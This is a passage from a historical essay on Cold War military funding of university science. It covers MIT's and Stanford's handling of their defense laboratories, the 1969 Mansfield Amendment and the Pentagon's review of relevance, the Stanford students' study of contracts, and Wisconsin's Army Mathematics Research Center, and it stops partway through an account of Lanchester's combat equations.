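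Lincoln arguably had the more direct link to the war that provoked the protests, since it had sent a radar unit to protect an American camp in Vietnam. But MIT kept Lincoln and gave up the laboratory that was closer to the students and to a finished weapon.

### Stanford bars classified research and sells its institute

The dispute at Stanford was at first about secrecy. In 1966 administrators admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had been running a study of electronic surveillance for the CIA for eight years, alongside classified work for the armed services. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie 1993) describes how two engineers, Frederick Terman and William Rambo, defended the contracts by arguing that academic freedom included a professor's right to choose classified research. Terman added that Harvard publicly banned such work but let it go on through consulting and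 joint programs with MIT, which he said some would call hypocrisy and others expediency.

A faculty committee largely agreed with them in 1967. It found little evidence that secrecy had eroded academic values and said keeping students out of classified projects would be an objectionable form of paternalism.

MIT's professors made a broader version of the argument. They feared that a university that judged research by political criteria would lose its independence and expose itself to pressure groups from both left and right. SACC summarized their view this way in a 1969 statement, which Ghachem (2024) quotes in *Remarks at May 17 2024 MIT Special Faculty Meeting*.

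The broad argument is a good one for open research. MIT's contracts committee did something close to what the defenders feared, because one of its criteria was whether a project would evoke favorable attitudes at MIT.

The argument is weaker for classified research. A professor who takes a secret contract needs the university to provide guarded rooms and let the government decide who may enter them and read the results. Colleagues and students without a clearance lose some of their freedom. Chomsky went further and argued that the clearance requirement meant people had to accept American security policy to work in the laboratory, so its research was not politically neutral to begin with.

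By 1969 the main target at Stanford was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit the university had set up in 1946 to do contract research for industry. Commercial work did not bring in enough money, so new managers turned to the military. In 1965 government contracts brought in 82 percent of SRI's revenue, and more than three quarters of that was military. SRI's projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand. In 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university itself.

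On April 9, 1969, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where Stanford did most of its classified work, and stayed for nine days. They used the laboratory's print shop to publish accounts of its research. Engineering dean Joseph Pettit announced that his school would take no more classified contracts, but critics were not satisfied. On April 24 the faculty senate passed guidelines that in effect banned classified research on campus. About $2 million in contracts at the electronics laboratories did not meet the guidelines.

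A committee of faculty and students had meanwhile split three ways over SRI. The majority wanted to sell SRI to itself under a contract that ruled out chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Others thought these terms were too vague to enforce and preferred to sell for the best price and spend the money well. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it.

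On May 13 the trustees decided to separate from SRI without restrictions, though they hoped it would do more social research. They said limits would cripple a first-rate institute, and SRI's staff strongly opposed a merger with the university. Under the terms announced in January 1970, SRI would pay 1 percent of its gross operating revenue each year until it had paid $25 million, which would take 43 years at its 1969 revenue of $58 million.

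### Separation or conversion

Separating a laboratory from the university could satisfy protesters who wanted military research off the campus. Those who wanted less military research anywhere needed conversion, in which the university would keep control of the laboratory and move its staff to civilian problems. For this reason Chomsky, one of their strongest critics, wanted MIT to keep both laboratories. Stanford's protesters opposed the sale of SRI and planned to run a newspaper advertisement titled "SRI is a Bad Risk", according to the April Third Movement's *Historical Archive*.

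A New York Times editorial in June 1969 also favored keeping the MIT laboratories. It argued that if MIT gave them up, the armed services would expand their own laboratories or give huge contracts to aerospace companies, and university scientists would lose influence over military policy.

One of MIT's engineering laboratories had already shown that conversion to civilian research was possible. In 1966 the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in outside contracts from defense sponsors, all for unclassified research related to missile re-entry and space exploration. After months of discussion, its members decided this was out of balance and looked for other problems that needed the same physics. They began to study smoke from power plants, smog from engines, the spread of bladder infections and ways to take salt out of seawater. By 1969 the laboratory's outside contracts had doubled in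 value, and only 35 percent of the money came from defense sources.

This case is better evidence of how sponsors affect the choice of problems than historians of postwar physics usually have, because the same people, using the same methods, chose different problems once they looked for different sponsors. Ronald Probstein, who described the change on March 4, said that the real effort was in converting their own thinking and that funders had turned down many of their proposals.

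However, the Instrumentation Laboratory spent about $53 million in 1967, nearly ninety times as much as the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory received in 1969. To convert to civilian work, it would have needed civilian funding on a scale that Congress and the Nixon administration were not providing. Ascher Shapiro, also of the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, supported separation in March 1970. He argued that national budgets caused the militarization of research, and that converting MIT's laboratories would only increase the competition for scarce civilian money.

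Conversion also needed the consent of employees who opposed it. At the Instrumentation Laboratory, 236 employees signed a petition supporting Poseidon, and a union with 860 members at the laboratories threatened to sue if MIT cut back research. Charles Broxmeyer, an Instrumentation Laboratory engineer, told the Pounds Panel that professors were making scapegoats of the laboratories because they felt guilty about Hiroshima and could not stop the war in Vietnam. SRI's employees showed little support for any limits on their contracts.

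Johnson and Stanford's trustees gave nearly the same reason for separation, that restrictions would harm a capable laboratory. This assumed that the capability was worth preserving, which the protesters questioned. The protesters had the stronger argument about what separation would do, but the administrators were probably right that conversion would fail without new federal money.

### Where the work went

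Stanford's ban on classified research changed where scientists worked more than what they worked on. The Systems Techniques Laboratory, another center of military electronics, closed by the fall of 1969. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 in overhead with them, and six others went into business for themselves. Protesters had expected such moves, and a paper in their archive suggested that faculty from the Applied Electronics Laboratory might consult for SRI if Stanford gave it up.

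The ban kept secret contracts away from students but did not cover open research for the Pentagon. A group of graduate students later investigated what the military wanted from that open research.

The Draper Laboratory became a separate division of MIT in June 1970, with its own board. The board's first aim was to find a future for the laboratory that both its staff and its sponsors would accept. The board chose to make the laboratory a nonprofit corporation, partly because military sponsors valued the laboratory's advice on what to buy and would trust it more if the laboratory had no profit motive. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) lists the board's three aims, which did not include converting the laboratory to civilian work.

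The laboratory's spending fell by about 8 percent, to $46 million, in its first year as a division. Spending fell by the same proportion at Lincoln, which MIT had kept, so the separation probably had little to do with the decline. The laboratory took on some medical and industrial projects. MIT had released it from the rules meant to end weapons work like its Poseidon guidance system, which performed well in tests and on submarine patrols.

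Draper became fully independent in 1973 but stayed in buildings next to the campus. It worked on guidance for the Trident and Minuteman missiles, and later for the space shuttle. In 1980 Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the laboratory's board had ties to MIT and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. The MIT catalogue offered students the chance to study guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles.

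The separation worked against the protesters in one way, because MIT lost its say over the laboratory's weapons contracts. As long as MIT owned the laboratory, it could refuse a contract, and for a few months it had a committee to advise it on which ones to refuse. Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, overlooks this change in concluding that "in every way that mattered, nothing had changed except on paper".

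MIT's ownership of Lincoln, however, did little to shift the laboratory toward civilian work. In 1970–71 the staff working on air traffic control grew from 10 to 28, and others developed computer-based instructions that let medical aides treat patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. But these projects remained a small part of the laboratory's work, and civilian agencies had little research money to offer.

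In the early 1980s Lincoln came to rely on the Strategic Defense Initiative for roughly a quarter of its money. A second MIT panel found in 1986 that the laboratory had not met the Pounds Panel's goals for civilian research and education. John Deutch, then MIT's provost, said that the 1969 strategy "has just not worked out" and was unlikely to work soon, given the priorities in Washington. MIT took no steps to give up the laboratory and still ran it in 2024, according to The Tech's *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (2024).

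## The 1969 law that limited Pentagon money to military research

While MIT and Stanford argued over their laboratories, Congress tried to change who paid for open research in university departments. In November 1969 it passed *Public Law 91-121*, which authorized the year's spending on weapons and military research. Section 203 barred the Pentagon from using that money for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

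Scientists who set limits on military funding usually tried to keep weapons work separate from basic research. Section 203 instead barred the military from funding nonmilitary research, and it did not restrict weapons work.

### What Mansfield and Fulbright wanted

J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the provision, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants*. It was soon named after the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield of Montana, who defended it in public.

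Mansfield's complaint was that science had come to depend on the wrong agency, not that military research was wrong or that professors should refuse it. In remarks printed in Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* in February 1970, he said that the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million at NSF. He said the military's job was "not to support academic research" but to obtain research that a reasonable person would connect to its known needs.

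Mansfield suggested that by the end of fiscal 1971 the Pentagon's spending on academic research should be no more than a quarter of NSF's. If NSF's budget had stayed the same, this limit would have meant a cut of about $240 million. Congress and the president could then decide whether to give NSF more money or let the total fall. Mansfield said a lower total would not be a national calamity.

Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, thought Fulbright also wanted to move pure research to the NSF, but doubted that the money would move with it. There was also reason to expect the Pentagon to evade the law. It had previously counted a project as military if it "increased the nation's capability", and the Crimson's sources in Washington predicted that officials would adopt a similar definition again.

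John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, disputed Mansfield's figures, which he said included a good deal of applied and classified work. He also argued that NSF could not simply take over the research the military needed. NSF staff would have to attend the services' briefings and visit their laboratories to know which results mattered, he said, and without that involvement NSF would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman". This argument justifies Navy funding of sonar research much better than Army funding of pure mathematics.

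Taken literally, the new test ruled out most basic research. Work with no specific application in mind can hardly have a direct relationship to a specific military function, unless it is judged by the funder's purpose rather than the scientist's. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, judged it by the funder's purpose. He told Physics Today that the Pentagon had no basic research if the term meant knowledge for its own sake, because it paid for knowledge that somebody else would use to solve a problem. He admitted that it was very difficult to link a project to a military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

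### Thousands of projects and no common standard

Foster's office at the Pentagon first told Fulbright that it had long supported only relevant research and expected no new kind of review. Mansfield answered that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures". David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, then promised to comply. In a memorandum on December 2, he ordered managers to write a plain statement of each project's military purpose and to end any project that had none. He still described Section 203 in the memorandum as a restatement of existing policy. Packard also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine doubtful cases, but the Academy did not want to judge military relevance instead of scientific merit.

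In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out what the Pentagon had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, published that June, found that no senior Pentagon official had explained what "direct and apparent" or "specific" meant. An official in Foster's office told the auditors that relevance was a matter of individual judgment and that, in his opinion, there should be no specific criteria. Each service and agency therefore reviewed its projects in its own way.

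| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Rejected | Share rejected | Rejected projects with fiscal 1970 money | Fiscal 1970 money, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | 14 | 0.4 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | 134 | 4.6 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | 72 | 3.9 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% | 220 | 8.8 |

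The $8.8 million was about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The services had already committed $6.6 million of it or were spending it in their own laboratories, so they canceled only $2.2 million in planned spending. One year's money understates the effect, because the services paid for most projects in installments. The 72 Air Force projects had received nearly $19 million in earlier years and would probably have received more. Still, the sums were tiny compared with the shift Mansfield had proposed.

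The reviewers often disagreed. All of the Army's rejections came from a single office in Durham, North Carolina, which handled the Army's university contracts in mathematics and the physical sciences. The office judged 78 of its 487 projects not relevant enough, and 28 of those had money from fiscal 1970 or later. Headquarters reversed the decision on 14 of the 28 and told the auditors that Durham had been too strict.

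In the Navy, six officials reviewed each project in turn, and each could overrule the one before. The first two, scientific officers who worked directly with the program, rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics. By the end of the review, the total had risen to 47 rejections. The Chief of Naval Research, who made the final decision, said he had turned down physics several steps removed from the Navy's direct needs.

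The Air Force's first panels rejected 82 projects, under a rule that let any one member reject a project. Senior officers raised the number to 95, and a special committee raised it to 202. A civilian official then reversed about 42 percent of those decisions, reinstating 73 of 88 astronomy projects. He said the committee's members came from other sciences and seemed not to know how astronomy could help with communications and surveillance.

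There were reasons for these reversals, and officers can be expected to think well of the programs they run. But a project's chances depended on which service paid for it, how many officials reviewed it, and how indirect a link each would accept between a result and its military use.

### Cavities, topology and other rejected projects

The Navy had spent $256,033 over 14 years on experiments testing whether adding certain minerals to laboratory animals' diets reduced tooth decay. Naval officials decided that the project failed the law's test because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. GAO thought the National Institutes of Health was a more suitable sponsor, a view closer to Mansfield's own reasoning.

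The Army's project in algebraic topology, a branch of mathematics that uses algebra to study shapes and spaces, is a clearer case. The Army had spent about $214,000 on it over ten years. The National Academy of Sciences had rated the proposal favorably, and two Army laboratories gave it good marks overall. But the laboratories that evaluated it also called its military relevance weak, and in eight later rounds of consultation none of them said it mattered to the Army. The Army had been funding good mathematics as a small science foundation would, which Mansfield wanted to stop.

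Other decisions depended on whether the problem was unique to the military. The Air Force dropped a $56,801 project on a better rabies vaccine for Southeast Asia and elsewhere because civilians get rabies too and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had studied it for over 30 years. The scientist in charge already had an NIH grant. The Air Force also gave up a study of whistling swans around the Chesapeake Bay, meant to help pilots avoid hitting them. Records showed one collision between a swan and a civilian aircraft, in 1962.

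The Navy had spent about $4.6 million over 15 years locating radio stars, work that helped develop new navigation systems. It rejected the project because it would take a long time and involve scientists all over the world, and because the reviewer judged that it had no direct relationship to naval needs. The Air Force, however, kept most of its astronomy because it might have uses.

In nuclear physics, top officials used the review to change the direction of whole programs. The Air Force ended its program, which had cost about $12 million, and moved the only project that passed the review to another program. The Navy turned down 29 of its 52 nuclear physics projects because its research chief wanted the program to concentrate on controlling fusion on earth rather than on energy sources in the universe. The Navy also decided to drop its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particles.

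### ARPA passes everything

ARPA, later renamed DARPA, was already the main sponsor of AI laboratories. It approved all 403 of its projects. Each project had to have at least one potential military application, but ARPA saw no need to list the military functions that would count. Program managers wrote the justifications, sometimes with help from the contractors, and the agency's leaders checked a sample.

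ARPA's director told a House committee that the agency's new managers had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed the work toward defense, so Section 203 only repeated their criteria and made them put their reasons in writing. That could explain why ARPA rejected few projects, but it is harder to accept that it rejected none, especially because the Navy and Air Force each rejected about one project in twelve.

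GAO questioned several of ARPA's behavioral science projects. The largest was a joint effort at two universities to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, on which ARPA had spent $4.1 million and planned to spend $5.5 million more. One of the universities said, and ARPA confirmed, that the tools were meant to let researchers call up data, analyze them and test theories. GAO pointed out that Congress had told NSF to support this kind of work.

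ARPA's relevance statement described the same software as a military tool that could map harbor depths, help explain why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down many enemy planes, or plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes over enemy territory. The software might well have done all of these, as almost any good set of statistical programs could.

### A weaker rule and a partial transfer to NSF

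Physicists had feared much worse. Davis (1970) warned in a Physics Today editorial that a "meat-axe treatment" of Pentagon-supported research could bring "genuine disaster" to a field already short of money. Physics was vulnerable to such cuts. In January 1971, Physics Today reported that a speaker named York had said four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, supplied 99 percent of the government's money for research in university physics departments.

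Ordinary budget cuts caused most of the loss in Pentagon funding for university research in 1970. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* that the Pentagon would spend about $20 million less on university research than in 1969, and that perhaps $5 million of this involved projects caught by the amendment, Section 203. The effects of the budget cuts and the law were hard to separate. In Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, an Air Force official explained that the budget had to fall by far more than the value of the doubtful projects, so his service used the law mainly to choose which programs to cut. The Air Force also applied the law's test to some money left over from earlier years, which the law did not require. Without Section 203, the Pentagon might have cut much of the same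 money from other projects.

The House Armed Services Committee thought the restriction endangered research that the country would need in five to ten years, and in May 1970 the House voted to drop it. Mansfield and others hoped to keep it. In October Congress settled on a weaker rule in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). Section 204 required only that a project have, "in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense", "a potential relationship to a ...". The relationship no longer had to be direct, apparent or tied to a specific function, and the Secretary ran the department that wanted to spend the money, so almost any project the Pentagon favored could pass.

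Section 205 stated Mansfield's larger aim, that NSF should provide a bigger share of the government's support for basic research. It was a "sense of the Congress", an expression of opinion that did not shift any funding by itself.

NSF's research project grants rose from $161.7 million in fiscal 1970 to $174.6 million in fiscal 1971, according to the National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1971* (1972). The increase was larger than the $8.8 million in rejected projects, but NSF also had to consider applicants whom the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency had dropped. Its director, William McElroy, wrote that some of the growth merely made up for research support that other agencies had been forced to drop. He had also said that projects cut under the Mansfield Amendment would have to compete on the same terms as all the others. Mathematicians who had lost Army support had little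 new money to compete for, because NSF's grants in mathematics rose by less than $300,000, to $12.9 million.

NSF physics grants came to $31.1 million in fiscal 1971, about 2.5 percent more than in 1969 and not enough to keep up with rising costs. Physics Today reported in April 1971 that NSF wanted to raise its physics budget to $43 million in fiscal 1972. The administration's request also included $12.8 million for ARPA's interdisciplinary laboratories at universities, which were losing most of their ARPA support, and $1.8 million for the National Magnet Laboratory, which the Air Force was about to stop funding. These moves from military to civilian sponsors were what Mansfield had wanted, and they were larger than anything produced by the 1970 review, in which ARPA had found none of its research irrelevant.

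However, the transfers did not shrink the Pentagon's research. Physics Today estimated that they freed about $15 million that the department could in principle spend on other basic research, and its total research budget was due to rise from $1.47 billion to $1.63 billion. The extra NSF money did not reach everyone, and Physics Today found that young theorists had particular trouble because reviewers often gave weight to an applicant's reputation. A year later Reynolds, a member of NSF's governing board, said in Physics Today that physics had suffered greatly because NSF's physics budget had not grown enough to take on the grants that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had dropped.

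Congress made the weaker rule permanent by writing it into the U.S. Code in 1988, then loosened it again in 1993. Under the current version, in the code's *Research and Engineering Generally*, the secretary of defense or the secretary of the military service paying for a project must consider it "of potential interest" to the Pentagon.

### The same research in military terms

Most of the work created by Section 203 was writing and revising project descriptions. The Navy told its reviewers to sort projects into three groups, including one for projects whose title or stated objective failed the test but "could be revised to meet the requirement". The Office of Naval Research gave its scientific officers a list of nine functions, including surveillance, navigation, weaponry and "Navy environment", to work into titles and justifications. The Army's chief scientist in Durham decided that almost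 all existing relevance statements needed clarifying, and his staff rewrote them in everyday language. Officials from the services told GAO that nearly any project could be made relevant with the "proper phrases".

The services had worked around an earlier limit. In 1954 an executive order told agencies other than NSF to support basic research only in areas closely related to their missions. According to the official history of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, quoted in GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, the office got around the order by "a skillful exercise in semantics" and carried on as before. By the late 1960s about half of its projects were what it called pioneering research, in which scientists could work without much concern for usefulness. When NSF ran short of money for a study of gamma rays from the remains of exploded stars,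 it sent the scientist to the Air Force, which paid $602,800.

Section 203 had more effect than the 1954 order. The Air Force office rejected 115 projects, 10 percent of those it had under way, although Packard had said the law changed nothing. It then required each new project to have a "direct and coherent" relationship to an Air Force function, and its staff had to consider whether another agency should pay instead and record the answer in writing. The Air Force made these rules itself, so they did not depend on the wording that Congress abandoned in October 1970. Early in 1971 Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge as science adviser, said that the Pentagon's direction was still compatible with "the notion of relevance" even though the restriction had eased.

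The law therefore separated some basic research from the military, mainly in nuclear and particle physics, and led officials to redescribe much of the rest. GAO counted the projects that failed but not those that passed after an official had reworded their descriptions, so the size of the second group is unknown. The new descriptions were not necessarily false. The Navy's interest in sweat glands was real even if the biologist never thought about submarines, and Congress learned more from a clear statement of that interest than from the word "basic." But an official who must justify every project in terms of surveillance or weaponry has a reason to prefer proposals that are easy to justify, and scientists who want the money can learn to write them. So a law meant to reduce the military's influence on academic science may have increased it wherever military money remained.

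This pressure had already led the Air Force's research office to stop supporting a university study of how people's attitudes change in developing countries. The office told the contractor that it now had to show relevance for every project and guarantee that the work would not "invite attack from Congress, the press or the general public".

The amendment posed a different problem for some professors, who had told students that their Pentagon contracts paid for pure science. The Pentagon now had to state in writing that the same contracts served the armed forces. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* reports that the amendment forced the department to explain this military relevance more carefully, and at Stanford graduate students compared the Pentagon's descriptions with those their professors had given.

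## What inspections of "basic" contracts found at Stanford and Wisconsin

The Stanford graduate students worked from short statements in Pentagon files about the purpose of each research project. At the University of Wisconsin, other critics examined the records of an Army-funded mathematics institute. In both cases, most of the evidence comes from opponents of military research, though much of it consists of the sponsors' own documents and interviews with officials.

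### Two descriptions of each Stanford project

The Stanford students ran a faculty-sponsored course on how a generation of defense money had affected the university. According to Leslie, they surveyed professors, interviewed military officials, read contracts and searched the computer files of the Defense Documentation Center, where the Pentagon kept its statements. They covered all 111 Pentagon contracts active at Stanford on February 9, 1971. Of these, 96 were for research and totaled $12.6 million, and 15 were for development and totaled $1.5 million. Two members of the group, Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, summarized the results in *Science* in 1974.

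Stanford had barred classified research in 1969, so a scientist who refused only classified work could have taken these contracts. The 96 research contracts came from a single budget line for basic research, so a scientist who accepted only basic research (6.1) money could have taken those too.

For each project, the students wrote a summary based on the professor's proposals, the contract and a questionnaire. They put this summary next to the sponsor's statement and invited the professor to comment. Professors usually described broad scientific questions, while sponsors described a narrower set of military uses. The students also matched the research contracts to each service's published list of research aims. Glantz and Albers report that all but six contracts could be matched, although the Army matches relied on educated guesses because the Army's booklet left out project numbers.

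Some professors and sponsors wanted the same thing. One Army contract paid for research on aircraft structures, which the Army linked in its statement to the use of new composite materials in future helicopters. The budget line that funded the contract was the first of 32 helicopter items on a list the Army gave the Senate.

In other cases the sponsor wanted a by-product of the research. Robert Hofstadter, whose earlier accelerator work had produced no device for the Navy, now shared a Navy contract for a superconducting accelerator. Most of the physics planned for its beam had no apparent military application, but the machine needed a very large refrigerator to cool its parts with liquid helium. Robert Frosch, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told senators that refrigeration on this scale would allow more compact electronics and better radar and electronic warfare systems.

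The development contracts were closer to equipment. Under two of them, Stanford engineers worked on devices that carry signals as sound waves along the surface of a solid. According to a 1971 trade journal, designers of electronic warfare systems wanted such devices because an aircraft that receives a radar pulse, delays it slightly and sends it back appears farther away than it is. The journal mentioned components developed at Stanford as a way to reduce signal loss.

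### Amorphous semiconductors and night vision

William Spicer's "Fundamental Investigation of Amorphous Semiconductors and Transition Metal Oxides", funded by the Army Research Office, best shows how far the two descriptions could differ. Amorphous materials lack the regular arrangement of atoms found in crystals, and Spicer wanted to know how this disorder changes their electronic properties. His group shone light on samples such as amorphous germanium and measured the electrons that came off. The other half of the contract covered metal oxides, including a vanadium oxide that conducts electricity only above 67°C, although standard calculations predicted that it would always be a good conductor.

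In its statement, the Army also mentioned fundamental information about these materials, but it then connected the disorder with their ability to emit electrons when light strikes them. It called this emission a crucial function of the photocathodes in night viewing devices, which use the electrons to produce a brighter image from faint light.

Spicer called the statement "a misstatement of the facts" and wrote that "absolutely no connection can be made" between his studies and that function. He later explained that the photocathodes then in use contained antimony and alkali metals, and were so unlike germanium and so full of defects that results on amorphous germanium were very unlikely to apply to them. Newer photocathodes might use crystals such as gallium arsenide, but these became useless long before they were nearly as disordered as amorphous germanium. He admitted that he could not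 completely rule out a contribution to night vision, but thought it no more likely than if a civilian agency had funded the work.

Robert Mace, who monitored the contract for the Army, stood by the statement, although he thought computer processing had made the wording stilted. He referred the students to John Dawson, the chief scientist of the Army Research Office, who said, "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." Dawson could see why Spicer did not recognize his research in the Army's description, but he rejected the claim that the two were unconnected.

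Spicer knew of the Army's interest, since he contributed a paper to an Army conference on night vision research. The director of the Army's Night Vision Laboratory said there that he hoped the laboratory's talks would give professors a chance to tailor their research to its needs. This does not refute Spicer's specific argument about the physics, which the Army officials apparently did not answer. But a sponsor can reasonably pay for a small chance of a useful result, and Spicer's later statement allowed for one.

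### How selection can steer research without orders

Glantz and Albers explained the two descriptions without accusing anyone of lying. In their account, the services began with a practical military problem, such as whether a foot soldier could communicate with his commander. Military laboratories and commands translated the problem into a need for equipment, such as a new radio, and then into a technical need, such as circuits that use very little power. The service's research office compared that need with existing technology and drew up a list of research aims. Stanford held an Army contract for this kind of circuit.

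Professors sent in their own ideas, mostly without an invitation. At the Army Research Office, a proposal needed two approvals. Referees chosen through the National Academy of Sciences judged its scientific merit, and scientists in a military laboratory judged whether the work, if it succeeded, would help their own. Three Pentagon research officials told the students that agencies received four to ten proposals for each one they accepted, and could pick those closest to their goals.

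Suppose an agency receives 100 equally good proposals, 30 of which would help a military laboratory, and has money for 20. It can choose all 20 from those 30. Every funded professor then works on a problem he or she chose, but all of the funded research is relevant to the military, compared with only 30 percent of the proposals. The effect on science as a whole depends on whether the other 70 proposals can be funded elsewhere.

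Professors can also change what they propose to suit a sponsor. Glantz and Albers found no "arm-twisting" when a professor showed no interest in a project an official had suggested. But in 1968 Stanford's engineering school advised its faculty to keep in close touch with their sponsors' technical staff, noting that this would help when contracts came up for renewal. Sponsors also encouraged contact. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981) quotes a Navy invitation to a 1974 meeting in San Francisco where laser researchers could hear which university projects had served ARPA's mission and discuss possible proposals with the staff.

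The mathematician Morris Hirsch described the scientist's side of this in a 1986 panel discussion, published as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (Browder, Chandra and colleagues, 1987). He imagined a researcher who has been turned down by a poor civilian agency and considers applying to a rich military one. The researcher starts to wonder whether dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time, might be "useful for tracking missiles".

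Jagdish Chandra, who directed mathematics at the Army Research Office, gave the same panel the funder's view. He said that quality was the first requirement, that mathematicians submitted their own ideas, and that the office never told anyone to solve a specific problem. He also said that it could fund only one proposal in six or one in ten. Chandra offered these facts as evidence that researchers were free. Glantz and Albers reported similar facts but thought that this much competition gave the Pentagon its influence.

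The students were right that Pentagon funding could change a field, but their study could not show how large the effect was. They examined contracts the Pentagon had funded but not proposals it had rejected, and they had no comparison with a similar university that took little defense money. Their best evidence that fields had changed was the opinion of officials, who said that without the Pentagon, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support and theoretical statistics would have developed in different areas. The officials had some reason to say so, because Congress was pressing them to show results. The article also overstates its case at the end, where it claims that the Pentagon considered a proposal's scientific worth only after finding a military need for it. Earlier, the article describes the two reviews as taking place at the same time.

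In 1969 Noam Chomsky wanted MIT to refuse several kinds of weapons work, but he later doubted that the Pentagon was steering researchers at all. In 2016 he said that "the military didn't care what you were doing", and the website Science and Revolution reprints the Glantz and Albers article as a reply. In his view, taxpayers were paying through the Pentagon to develop the high-tech industries of the future.

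Chomsky's description fits some of the earlier funding. Hirsch recalled that around 1960 he had a military fellowship, with formal orders to proceed to Bonn and discuss topology with a German mathematician. But another member of the panel, William Browder, said that the Pentagon's support for pure mathematics narrowed considerably in the early 1960s, toward areas close to applied mathematics. If so, the Pentagon was selecting research for relevance well before Congress demanded it in Section 203 of the 1969 defense law.

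### The Pentagon's reply

Washington newspapers reported on the Stanford study in August 1971, and the Pentagon responded with a position paper the next month. Officials agreed that the two sets of descriptions differed greatly but said this was to be expected, because the brochures they sent to universities did not ask professors to describe the military relevance of their proposals. The Pentagon's own project monitors wrote that part, in the statements that agencies used to screen projects. The officials also accepted some truth in the claim that Section 203 had provoked the differences.

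This is a good answer to any suggestion that professors hid the purpose of their work, since nobody had asked them to state it. But it does not rebut the argument about selection, and partly supports that argument, because the agencies screened projects using statements the professors had not written.

The Pentagon also chose not to ask scientists to state military uses in the paperwork. When the journal Science looked into this in 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that asking might drive away the best of them. Edward Reilley, one of the Pentagon's research officials, said such statements would "advertise" the military's weaknesses, and that no professor could be expected to know its needs. The reporter concluded that the Pentagon was sparing scientists from having to think about how their results would be used.

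Section 203 weakens the students' evidence more than they acknowledged. The Army office in Durham where Mace and Dawson worked had rewritten its relevance statements for the review that the law required. Mace told the students that the statements only put into writing the principles on which the Army had always chosen projects. He could hardly have said otherwise without admitting that the Army had funded research it did not need. The sentence about night vision therefore shows how the Army justified Spicer's contract in 1971, but it is weak evidence of why the Army chose to fund it. The procedure for reviewing proposals is better evidence, because it applied to every applicant and did not depend on how an official worded a statement afterwards.

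### The Army Mathematics Research Center

At Wisconsin the Army paid for a whole institute instead of just choosing among proposals. The Army Mathematics Research Center opened there in 1956. According to Science for the People's *Calculus for Conquest* (1973), it had a director, nine permanent staff members and 37 visiting researchers. The Army spent $1.3 million a year on it, about 43 percent of all its money for university mathematics. The permanent staff were also professors in ordinary departments, but they held security clearances, and a committee of Army mathematicians had to approve the director.

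The center's mathematicians published their papers, and a university rule barred secret research. But the contract gave them four duties, only the first of which was research: to study mathematical methods that might be useful to the Army in the long run, to advise and assist the Army on mathematical problems, to bring Army scientists together with academic ones, and to enlarge the pool of mathematicians who knew the Army's problems and whom the government could call on in an emergency. A rule about secrecy or basic research would apply to the papers but not to the advice the mathematicians gave the Army.

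Students began protesting the center in the late 1960s. On August 24, 1970, four young men set off a bomb in a van outside Sterling Hall, which the center shared with the physics department. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was working on superconductivity and had nothing to do with the center. It injured four other people and largely missed the center's rooms, according to On Wisconsin's *The Blast That Changed Everything*. The center soon resumed work in another building and dropped the word "Army" from its name.

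Nearly everything in print about the Army Mathematics Research Center's advice to the Army comes from the Madison branch of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who wanted to close the center and replace it with a "People's Mathematics Research Center". The group's *The Struggle Against Army Math* (1974) tells how a member searching the university archives for the Army contract found the center's regular reports to the Army in a former university president's papers. The group chose which passages to print, but the passages are the center's own words, with names and dates.

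### Equations of combat

Some of the reports concern the Strategy and Tactics Analysis Group, an Army office in Maryland that ran war games on computers. In March 1968 David Howes of that office asked the center to help him measure combat effectiveness. Seven weeks later he came to Madison, where four of the center's mathematicians presented a solution they had since worked out for a special case.

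Science for the People thought the problem probably came from Lanchester's equations, which an English engineer devised around the time of the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of two forces whose soldiers can see and aim at each other. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy force:

d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

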